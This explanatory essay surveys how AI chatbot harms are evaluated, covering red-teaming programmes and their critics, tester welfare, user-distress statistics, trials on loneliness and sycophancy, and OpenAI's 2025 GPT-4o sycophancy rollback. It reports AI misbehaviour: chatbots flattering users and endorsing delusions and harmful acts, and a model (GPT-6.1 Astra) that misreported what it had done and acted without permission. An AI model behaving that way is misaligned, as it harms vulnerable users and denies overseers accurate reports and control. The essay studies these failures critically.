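A wrong answer about health can be harder to notice than a disturbing picture. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged the clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions. Testers also ran red-team exercises on unusual cases. One risk the developers had identified was that users leave out important details. Someone might ask about a sore calf without mentioning a recent long-haul flight, which can raise the risk of a blood clot.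 An answer about muscle strain could fit the question but be dangerous for that person, so the developers designed the product to ask follow-up questions.

In July 2026, Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, acknowledging that no single internal team has all the necessary languages, regional knowledge and expertise. It funded 18 university labs on six continents, which can choose their own research. One NYU group received $25,000 (NYU, 2026). If every lab received the same amount, the total would be $450,000.

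Because the gifts are unrestricted, the labs don't have to test any Microsoft product. A second part of the alliance is meant to bring outside specialists into red-team operations, which should do more to expose faults in particular products.

Other exercises have recruited large groups of people with less technical experience. Anthropic hired several hundred crowdworkers for an early study, told them to make its chatbot "behave badly", and had them judge its replies. The company published 38,961 of their attacks for others to use in testing models. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to get harmful content out of leading language models. The organisers made the event accessible to people who couldn't program, including children.

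Local testers may notice harms that a distant company would miss, but recruiting people from many places doesn't guarantee that they will test many different things. *Going PLACES* (2026) describes an exercise in which students in the Global South tested image generators for harms specific to their regions. The researchers sent monthly feedback to the students' supervisors to encourage new ideas, but frequent terms in the prompts included "red paint", "crimson liquid" and "red wine", which suggests that many students were using the same trick to get pictures of blood.

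### What critics say

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warn that companies and governments risk turning red teaming into "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer. They studied six exercises, on Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at DEF CON. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a model being withheld.

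This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases through public reports and news stories, and a company has little reason to publicise its tests of a product it cancelled. Tests can also lead a company to fix a fault before releasing the product. Microsoft says its tests of Bing Chat shaped the safeguards it added before launch.

The criticism of secrecy is harder to answer. Only three of the six exercises published examples of harmful behaviour, and details of repairs to public models were often missing, so outsiders could not tell whether the developers had dealt with the risks. Companies reply that publishing successful attacks would help attackers, but this doesn't explain why none of them disclosed the full cost. Feffer and colleagues also ask developers to name the important risks that they knowingly left untested. The homework company,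 for example, could admit, without giving anyone a new jailbreak, that it had never tested its bot on bereaved pupils.

Time and money also affect what testers find. The crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, and some kept returning to subjects where harmful replies were easy to get. Two of the other exercises lasted six or seven months. A tester paid for half an hour might get the homework bot to insult someone but would hardly have time to reveal the girl's hunger gradually over an evening.

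Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as leaks of private data. Fourteen covered both kinds, and two covered neither. Feffer and colleagues think the disputed harms receive too much attention, partly because trying to prevent them can lead to over-refusal. But a harm can be serious even when its boundaries are unclear. Counsellors may disagree about the best reply to the girl and still agree that the bot should not help her go without food.

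In all six cases, red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues do not want companies to abandon it. They propose a list of questions about who the testers are, what they are looking for, and who must act on the results.

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues at Microsoft Research are more concerned with whose judgement counts. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it consulted more than 50 experts, but most came from cybersecurity or from the teams that police online platforms. Social media companies once similarly relied on their own employees, and often underestimated harms to women and minorities. The researchers describe a tester who pretends to have a history of eating disorders and asks for dieting advice. Someone with no knowledge of eating disorders might play that part badly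 or fail to recognise a dangerous reply.

Microsoft's use of clinicians and university labs partly answers this criticism, but outsiders still depend on the company to grant them access and to act on their findings. Asking people from marginalised groups to act out their own mistreatment can also exploit them, especially if they are unpaid.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most exercises focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Red teaming began in the military, where officers took the enemy's side to challenge a whole plan. A team that did this for the homework company might ask whether the bot should be available at midnight, when no counsellor is there to help, a question that a search for jailbreaks would not raise.

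More recent critics question some red teams' scores. An attack success rate is the share of attacks that get a harmful answer, but researchers count success in different ways. If each attempt on a bot has an independent 10 per cent chance of working, a team that allows one attempt per prompt will report a rate of about 10 per cent, while a team that allows ten attempts and needs only one success will report about 65 per cent. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) adds that researchers apply different standards of harm, which affects their results.

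*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates can count as measurements of safety. Microsoft accepts part of this criticism, since its own researchers have found serious problems with common red-team metrics and with using AI models as judges. These problems matter less when a team only wants to find examples. A single transcript of the bot praising the girl's hunger proves that the fault exists, even if nobody can say how common it is.

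### The effect on testers

A tester might play the hungry girl one day and a racist or a child abuser the next. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this interactional labour because testers help create disturbing material as well as read it. They cite earlier accounts of red-teamers who suffered nightmares, guilt and intrusive thoughts.

People may feel distress even when they know the other party is a machine. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants had to give electric shocks to a virtual learner. The participants showed signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker but still significant when the learner communicated only through text, as a chatbot does. This makes distress among testers plausible, but a short experiment can't show how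 months of red-teaming would affect them.

Direct evidence about red-teamers is scarce, as *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) points out. Much of the concern about their mental health comes from studies of content moderators, who review disturbing posts for online platforms. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) finds that some moderators may face a higher risk of mental health problems, though it doesn't claim that the job causes them, and suggests that red-teamers could face similar risks. Anthropic's crowdworkers generally felt positive about their work, but they did short tasks, so their experience may not match that of full-time testers.

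Personal experience can make a tester better at the work and more vulnerable to it. Someone who has recovered from an eating disorder would know how the girl might describe her hunger and which replies could make her worse. The same replies might harm the tester, so the homework company should let its staff refuse the role without giving a reason.

*Going PLACES* warned its students about distressing images, let them leave at any time without consequences, and gave them a list of places to find psychological support. Bullwinkel and colleagues also recommend that testers be able to stop when they need to and have access to mental health support. Such help is of little use if people are afraid to ask for it. When nobody used the on-call therapists at one event, the organisers took this as a sign that the event was safe, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that people may stay away because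 of stigma. Employees may also worry about their jobs.

Automated tools can spare testers some of the worst material, but Bullwinkel and colleagues still want humans to judge conversations that require emotional intelligence or specialist knowledge. Gillespie and colleagues worry that automation will make the remaining testers less visible and divert money from supporting them.

### Testing for child abuse imagery

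A tester who gets an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material has created an illegal image. In *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025), the campaign group CARE explained that the risk of prosecution prevented developers from testing for this directly. It also cited figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, one of the few organisations permitted to search for such material, showing that AI-generated abuse imagery had doubled in a year.

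In November 2025, the UK government announced a solution that would let "authorised testers" from technology companies and child safety charities check before release whether models could produce this material, according to the BBC. Some campaigners wanted the government to go further. Later that month, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson presented amendments in the House of Lords that would give authorised people a legal defence, as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records.

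The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026, but not all of it came into force then. The law firm DWF reported in July that only certain provisions had taken effect on 29 June. In August the official text still marked a related section, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. That section creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying tools designed to produce abuse images.

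The testers' defence is separate. The Act lets ministers create it through regulations, and it protects only people they have authorised. A developer can therefore rely on it only once the regulations are in force and ministers have authorised the developer. Until then, the developer can still remove abuse imagery from its training data and test harmless prompts that might unexpectedly produce pictures of children, as Microsoft did with the trampoline. Those precautions reduce the risk, but they don't show whether a determined user could get the model to produce an abuse image.

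## Usage records and trials with users

A tester who plays the hungry girl can't tell the homework company how many of its pupils are like her, or whether the bot leaves them better or worse off. The company could estimate the number from its records of real conversations. To learn how the bot affects pupils, it would have to compare those who use it with similar pupils who use a different version or no bot.

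### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates of the share of weekly ChatGPT users, and of messages, that show three kinds of warning sign.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
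| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI gave only the percentages. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* calculated the numbers of people by multiplying those percentages by the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had claimed earlier that month. Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because one person can show several signs. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes hints.

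The estimate of 560,000 users doesn't show why they were using ChatGPT, though Windows Central describes them as turning to it for mental health help. Someone with signs of mania might, for example, be asking for help with a business plan.

ChatGPT has since grown to more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026). If 0.15 per cent of them still showed signs of suicidal intent, that would be more than 1.5 million people. However, OpenAI has replaced its models since 2025, and it warned in 2025 that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

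A weekly figure can't be turned into a yearly one. The total for the year must be between 1.2 million, if the same people showed these signs every week, and about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each kind of conversation and asked outside clinicians to review them. The guide to emotional reliance, for example, separates ordinary enjoyment of ChatGPT from attachment that interferes with a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI then looked for these signs in users' actual conversations. It acknowledges that a system sensitive enough to find a useful share of such rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones.

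As with the judge models that grade benchmarks, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate. If the system recognised 80 per cent of the users who show suicidal intent but wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else, the true number would be about half a million, not 1.2 million. OpenAI reports neither error rate. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out people who only hint at suicide and those who never mention it.

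OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the share of ChatGPT's replies that broke the company's rules by 65 per cent in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80 per cent in those about emotional reliance. It doesn't give the starting rates, so the 65 per cent cut could be a fall from 10 to 3.5 per cent or from 1 to 0.35 per cent. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared replies to difficult conversations found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

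Like benchmark scores, these figures describe what ChatGPT wrote, not what happened to the person who read it.

### Health questions

Microsoft AI (2026) found that nearly one in five health conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, concerned a personal symptom or condition. The researchers analysed more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026. They used a language model to sort the conversations into 12 categories and checked its work against experts' labels.

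That category also includes people who wanted help with test results or with managing an illness, according to Microsoft AI's *Health Check*. Axios' *Phones fuel more personal AI prompts* (2026) reports that about one in seven conversations about symptoms and conditions were on behalf of someone else, often a child, partner or ageing parent. So out of every 100 health conversations, nearly 20 were about a particular person's health, and about three of those concerned somebody other than the user. About 40 more were requests for general information, though Microsoft suspects that some of these also came from people worried about themselves.

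These figures give a company a reason to test medical answers carefully, because a wrong one could reach many sick people. They don't show how many answers were wrong or whether anyone followed them.

### Why a count can't show the cause

Suppose the homework company finds that 0.15 per cent of its pupils mention suicide in a given week. Some were in danger before they opened the bot, and may have turned to it because nobody else was awake. The bot may have comforted some pupils and made others worse. The company can't tell from the 0.15 per cent figure, because it would be the same whether the bot helped or harmed them.

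A comparison group would help to separate these possibilities. The company could choose 100 of 200 schools at random to receive the bot this term, make the rest wait until next term, and ask pupils in all 200 the same questions about their mood. With random assignment, a large difference between the groups would probably be due to the bot. If there were no difference, the bot might still have helped some pupils and harmed as many others.

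Most trials are too small to detect changes in the rarest harms. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in a harm's rate from 0.15 to 0.20 per cent, researchers would need about 110,000 people in each group. They also can't ethically give a suicidal person a chatbot they know is worse. Trials therefore measure milder and more common outcomes, such as loneliness.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

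*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger trials, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people, with an average age of 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of ChatGPT with three kinds of conversation. The versions used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. Participants could talk about anything, or were given either a personal topic each day, such as what they were grateful for, or an impersonal one, such as how history shaped technology.

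Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life. After adjustment for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people who used text (coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the expressive one). They were also less dependent (−0.07 and −0.11). Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness than free conversation (0.03) but less dependence (−0.06).

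All these effects are small. The largest difference in loneliness is about a twentieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's scores vary. The adjustment for time is also a weakness, because the version affected how long people talked. Participants spent 6.16 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.35 with text, so comparing people who spent equal time no longer compares randomly assigned groups.

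The finding that heavier users did worse is weaker evidence still. People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, less social and more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. But participants chose their own daily time, which ranged from one minute to nearly 28, and someone having a bad month might have talked to ChatGPT more because they were lonely. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't say whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused an overall fall in both loneliness and socialising.

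The trial gives a reason to doubt that a colder chatbot is safer. Among people who used the chatbot for longer each day, those with the neutral voice had less contact with others and more problematic use than those with text. An automated check of the messages also found that the neutral voice failed to offer support in 12.6 per cent of messages, compared with 8.3 per cent for the expressive voice.

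Researchers can test the effects of a chatbot's warmth more directly by assigning users different levels of it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial with 20 daily sessions in which the chatbot sought or avoided a relationship with the user at several intensities. Because participants didn't choose the intensity, a difference between the groups can't be merely the result of lonelier people preferring the warmer bot.

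### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common sycophantic advice was and how it affected people in two experiments with 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

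One study tested 11 models that were current at the time, including GPT-4o. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models' answers favoured the writer 51 per cent of the time on average. Their answers also endorsed 47 per cent of the actions in a set of statements about deception, self-harm and other harmful behaviour. Results for newer models may differ.

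The experiments compared people who received approval with people who received criticism. On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how far the approval group's average differed from the criticism group's.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
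| Imagined quarrel, with replies in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The live chat most closely resembled ordinary use. Participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns, and the approving chatbot endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models did. This one short conversation produced the effect, though it was smaller than in the imagined quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own conflict.

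When participants wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel, about 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval. Neither a friendlier style nor telling people that an AI had written the reply made a significant difference to their judgements. A notice reminding pupils that the homework bot is a machine would therefore probably not protect them from its flattery.

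People rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were about 13 per cent more willing to return for similar advice. That preference helps explain how training on ratings can make a model more flattering, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

The main limit of these experiments is that nobody received neutral advice. The gaps in the table combine the effects of approval and criticism, so they don't show how either group would compare with people who hadn't asked for advice. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. The participants were also English-speaking adults in the United States, and most of the results concern what they intended to do, not what they later did.

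*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total, one of which followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. By the end, people who used a sycophantic AI were almost as likely to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social contacts. When people could choose between styles, a majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood.

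### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also study a chatbot's effects by taking it away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from another device.

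Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 per cent of the topics in their conversations. Even so, loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the two-week group would be less lonely than about 54 per cent of the one-day group. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt more supported. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 of a standard deviation.

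Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked a chatbot. But only 7.7 per cent of the two-week group's written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people instead, and 42.3 per cent described little or no change in their social lives.

The trial found no clear effect on mood or general wellbeing. The paper's abstract reports that people spent more time socialising, but the average increase over the whole period wasn't statistically significant. The gap between the groups widened over time.

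More people also dropped out of the one-day group, where about 26 per cent didn't complete the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this, but they could only adjust for differences they had measured. They had chosen the sample size to detect an effect about three times as large as the one they found, and studies that are too small to detect an effect reliably tend to overestimate it when they do detect it. Everyone in the trial had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably missed the people most attached to their chatbots.

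Other trials have found that chatbots relieve loneliness, and the results may differ because the trials compare chatbots with different alternatives. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on chatbots that act as friends or partners, cites experiments in which talking to one temporarily relieved loneliness, more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, people who texted a chatbot every day benefited less than those who texted a randomly chosen human peer, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. A chatbot could therefore help a pupil who would otherwise sit alone, but leave one who would otherwise have called a friend worse off.

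### Safeguards that follow the whole conversation

A filter that judges one message at a time can miss warning signs that build up over a conversation. For example, the girl might write that she was too busy for lunch, then ask how many calories are in an apple, and later complain of feeling cold.

A filter that keeps track of earlier messages could combine the evidence from them. Suppose one pupil in 10,000 has stopped eating, and such pupils are three times as likely as others to send each of these messages. After one message, the chance that the sender has stopped eating is only 0.03 per cent. Each further message triples the odds, so after five they are 243 to 9,999, a chance of about 2 per cent. After eight, the chance is about 40 per cent. This calculation is too optimistic because it treats each message as independent evidence, when a pupil with nutrition homework might send all eight.

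OpenAI has worked since 2025 to keep safeguards reliable in long conversations. Its *Helping people when they need it most* describes this work, as well as research on how to respond when someone mentions suicide in one chat and then starts another. In October 2025, the company estimated that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in a test using long conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. It had also begun to pass some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before answering. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company says these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently.

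There is much less evidence that these measures help people. ChatGPT reminds users to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI's first report on teenage users, published in October 2026, found that in nearly half of their conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). It is hard to know what the reminder achieved without knowing how often teenagers would have stopped anyway. The reminder did very little if they would have stopped in 45 per cent of those conversations without it, but a lot if they would have stopped in only 20 per cent. OpenAI could measure the effect by leaving the reminder out of a random half of long sessions.

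Counting daily minutes of use may also miss some people at risk. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI reduced loneliness more for people who had used ChatGPT for longer overall, but their daily time on it made no difference.

Testers can check referral to a crisis line more easily, at least in part, because they can see whether the number appears. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews children's media, created more than a dozen test accounts on ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026. This version turns on automatically when a user's age information, or OpenAI's own estimate, suggests that the user is under 18. The Korea Times reports that the chatbot didn't reliably suggest a crisis line or professional help in the testers' sensitive conversations. Alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all.

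OpenAI replied that parents' and teenagers' accounts can take hours to link, and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. A dozen accounts are too few to estimate how often the alerts fail. But even if OpenAI is right, the delay leaves a gap in protection, since a parent may link the accounts because of something that happened that evening.

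Common Sense Media reported that alerts arrived only for accounts that had weeks of sensitive conversations. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays help. The homework company could avoid some of the delay by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. When the chance that a pupil has stopped eating reaches 2 per cent, the bot could ask whether she has eaten today and mention the school counsellor, which would do little harm if the suspicion is wrong. At 40 per cent, it could alert the school's safeguarding lead.

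Even a filter that checked every conversation in full would miss the loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found. If a pupil asks the bot about chemistry instead of calling a classmate as he used to, the record shows only an ordinary conversation about chemistry. The company could have the bot suggest working through some problems with a friend, but it would need another trial to learn whether pupils follow the suggestion.

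## Releases that went wrong without an outside attack

In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, OpenAI mistakenly released a version that flattered users, like the chatbot Cheng and colleagues had set up for an experiment. Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI have also had to withdraw or restrict chatbot features. None of these cases involved a break-in. Company statements, leaked documents and interviews with staff show some of what people inside these companies knew beforehand.

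### GPT-4o's flattery

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users immediately complained about its excessive praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

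Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists several dangerous replies that users reported. One person wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Some of these users may have been testing how far the chatbot would go, but OpenAI acknowledged that the model had fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

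The fault came from training, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers on several reward signals, such as correctness and safety. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also reward sycophancy.

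A small change in how much user approval counts toward the reward can reverse what a model learns. Suppose a user shows it a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the company's main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a fifth of the reward, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If it makes up two fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes something similar happened when its changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

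OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update, including fresher data and a change to the model's use of memory, may have combined to cause the problem. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, report a simpler explanation from inside the company, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

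Before releasing the model, OpenAI ran fixed tests of skills such as maths, coding and conversation. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". They included some questions about suicide and health, but no test for sycophancy. As a result, they largely missed the danger to users with no malicious intent, such as someone who wanted an honest opinion of a business plan.

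Results on the fixed tests generally looked good. OpenAI then A/B tested several versions, giving each to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other people's. The clear winner was a version that staff called HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

An A/B test of this kind was badly suited to finding the fault. Thumbs-up ratings had helped train the model and were also one of the test's measures of success, along with users' preferences and how much they used ChatGPT. A model that had learned to win approval at the expense of honesty would do well in both training and the test. The averages could also hide harm to a few people. If 15 of 10,000 test users were in a crisis, they would barely affect the result even if all of them disliked the new version. Some of them might have enjoyed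 being told they were right.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model in what it calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about its tone and style, and that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

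Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed the problem among themselves but didn't record it in the formal review. The difference still affects how to judge the decision, because in OpenAI's account managers overruled a vague unease, whereas the employees' account suggests the team had already identified the fault.

OpenAI decided to launch because the people who had tried the model liked it, and later said that this was the wrong call. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the company's account, the programmer Willison argues that the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' vibe checks. The choice was difficult, because testers disagree about tone and a company that stopped every launch when somebody felt uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed this launch while it wrote a test for what the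 testers had noticed. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and sycophancy was already against OpenAI's own Model Spec.

OpenAI had earlier warnings too. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other company leaders received emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. At the time, the company's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress.

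Some OpenAI staff had worried about vulnerable users for years. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

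Georgetown Law points to other possible causes, including departures from OpenAI's safety teams in 2024 and cuts to the time and resources for safety testing, which the Financial Times reported. These may have made a bad decision more likely, but they don't explain this one well, because the remaining staff did notice that something was wrong.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

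The rollback removed only the worst of ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was itself one of the recent updates that Altman had said made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG for its improvements in maths, science and coding.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Neither this count nor the share of users who show signs of distress shows how many crises ChatGPT caused. However, a transcript can show that the chatbot encouraged a delusion it should have questioned.

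### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch. These could block a launch even if the only evidence was rough measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B test results looked good. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates, and planned to let some volunteers try new models early.

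OpenAI began measuring sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives results from a test that uses a fixed set of messages resembling real use. Lower scores mean less sycophancy.

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version at the time | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were less common with the fast GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. OpenAI didn't give the original rate, so readers can't tell how common such replies remained. The April rollback had left much of the problem unsolved, and the GPT-4o version still in use in August scored almost three times as high for sycophancy as its replacement.

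OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training, which should reduce sycophancy more than a line in the system prompt would. But a model trained on a score can learn to satisfy the grader without improving in every way that matters to users. OpenAI would need to measure sycophancy to block a launch over it, but measuring it doesn't prove that the company would do so, and the GPT-5 system card doesn't give a score at which OpenAI would have refused to release the model.

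In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. It published the first results, which compared the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with the 3 October update, as an addition to the GPT-5 system card. In August 2026, OpenAI published a separate safety report for an update to a model already in use. The GPT-4o update had received much less attention because OpenAI expected its effects to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

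Outsiders can't easily check how these results affect decisions. In November, Georgetown Law (2025) asked whether the clinicians who advise OpenAI are independent, and whether they can change the product when their advice conflicts with the company's commercial goals. In an earlier brief, it had asked who authorised the April update and what threshold the model had to meet, but OpenAI answers neither of those questions in its published account.

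OpenAI also had a reason to loosen its standards. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. According to four employees, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October 2025 that the company faced more competitive pressure than ever and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose from several personalities, including a "friendly" one. A friendly style isn't necessarily sycophantic, but a target for daily use rewards the same behaviour that had made HH look successful.

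The best evidence that a model's behaviour can stop its launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was sometimes dishonest about what it had or hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

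Deception was on the list of blocking concerns from May 2025, so OpenAI kept at least that part of its promise. But GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were most serious when it acted on a user's behalf, and by then OpenAI had a separate reason to worry about them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by GPT-6 Astra, including with an alignment test that could block internal use. This doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a capable, popular model whose only serious fault was flattery. OpenAI has not announced holding back a model for that reason.

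Later models seem less likely to flatter. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes another Wall Street Journal report, cites two outside studies. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

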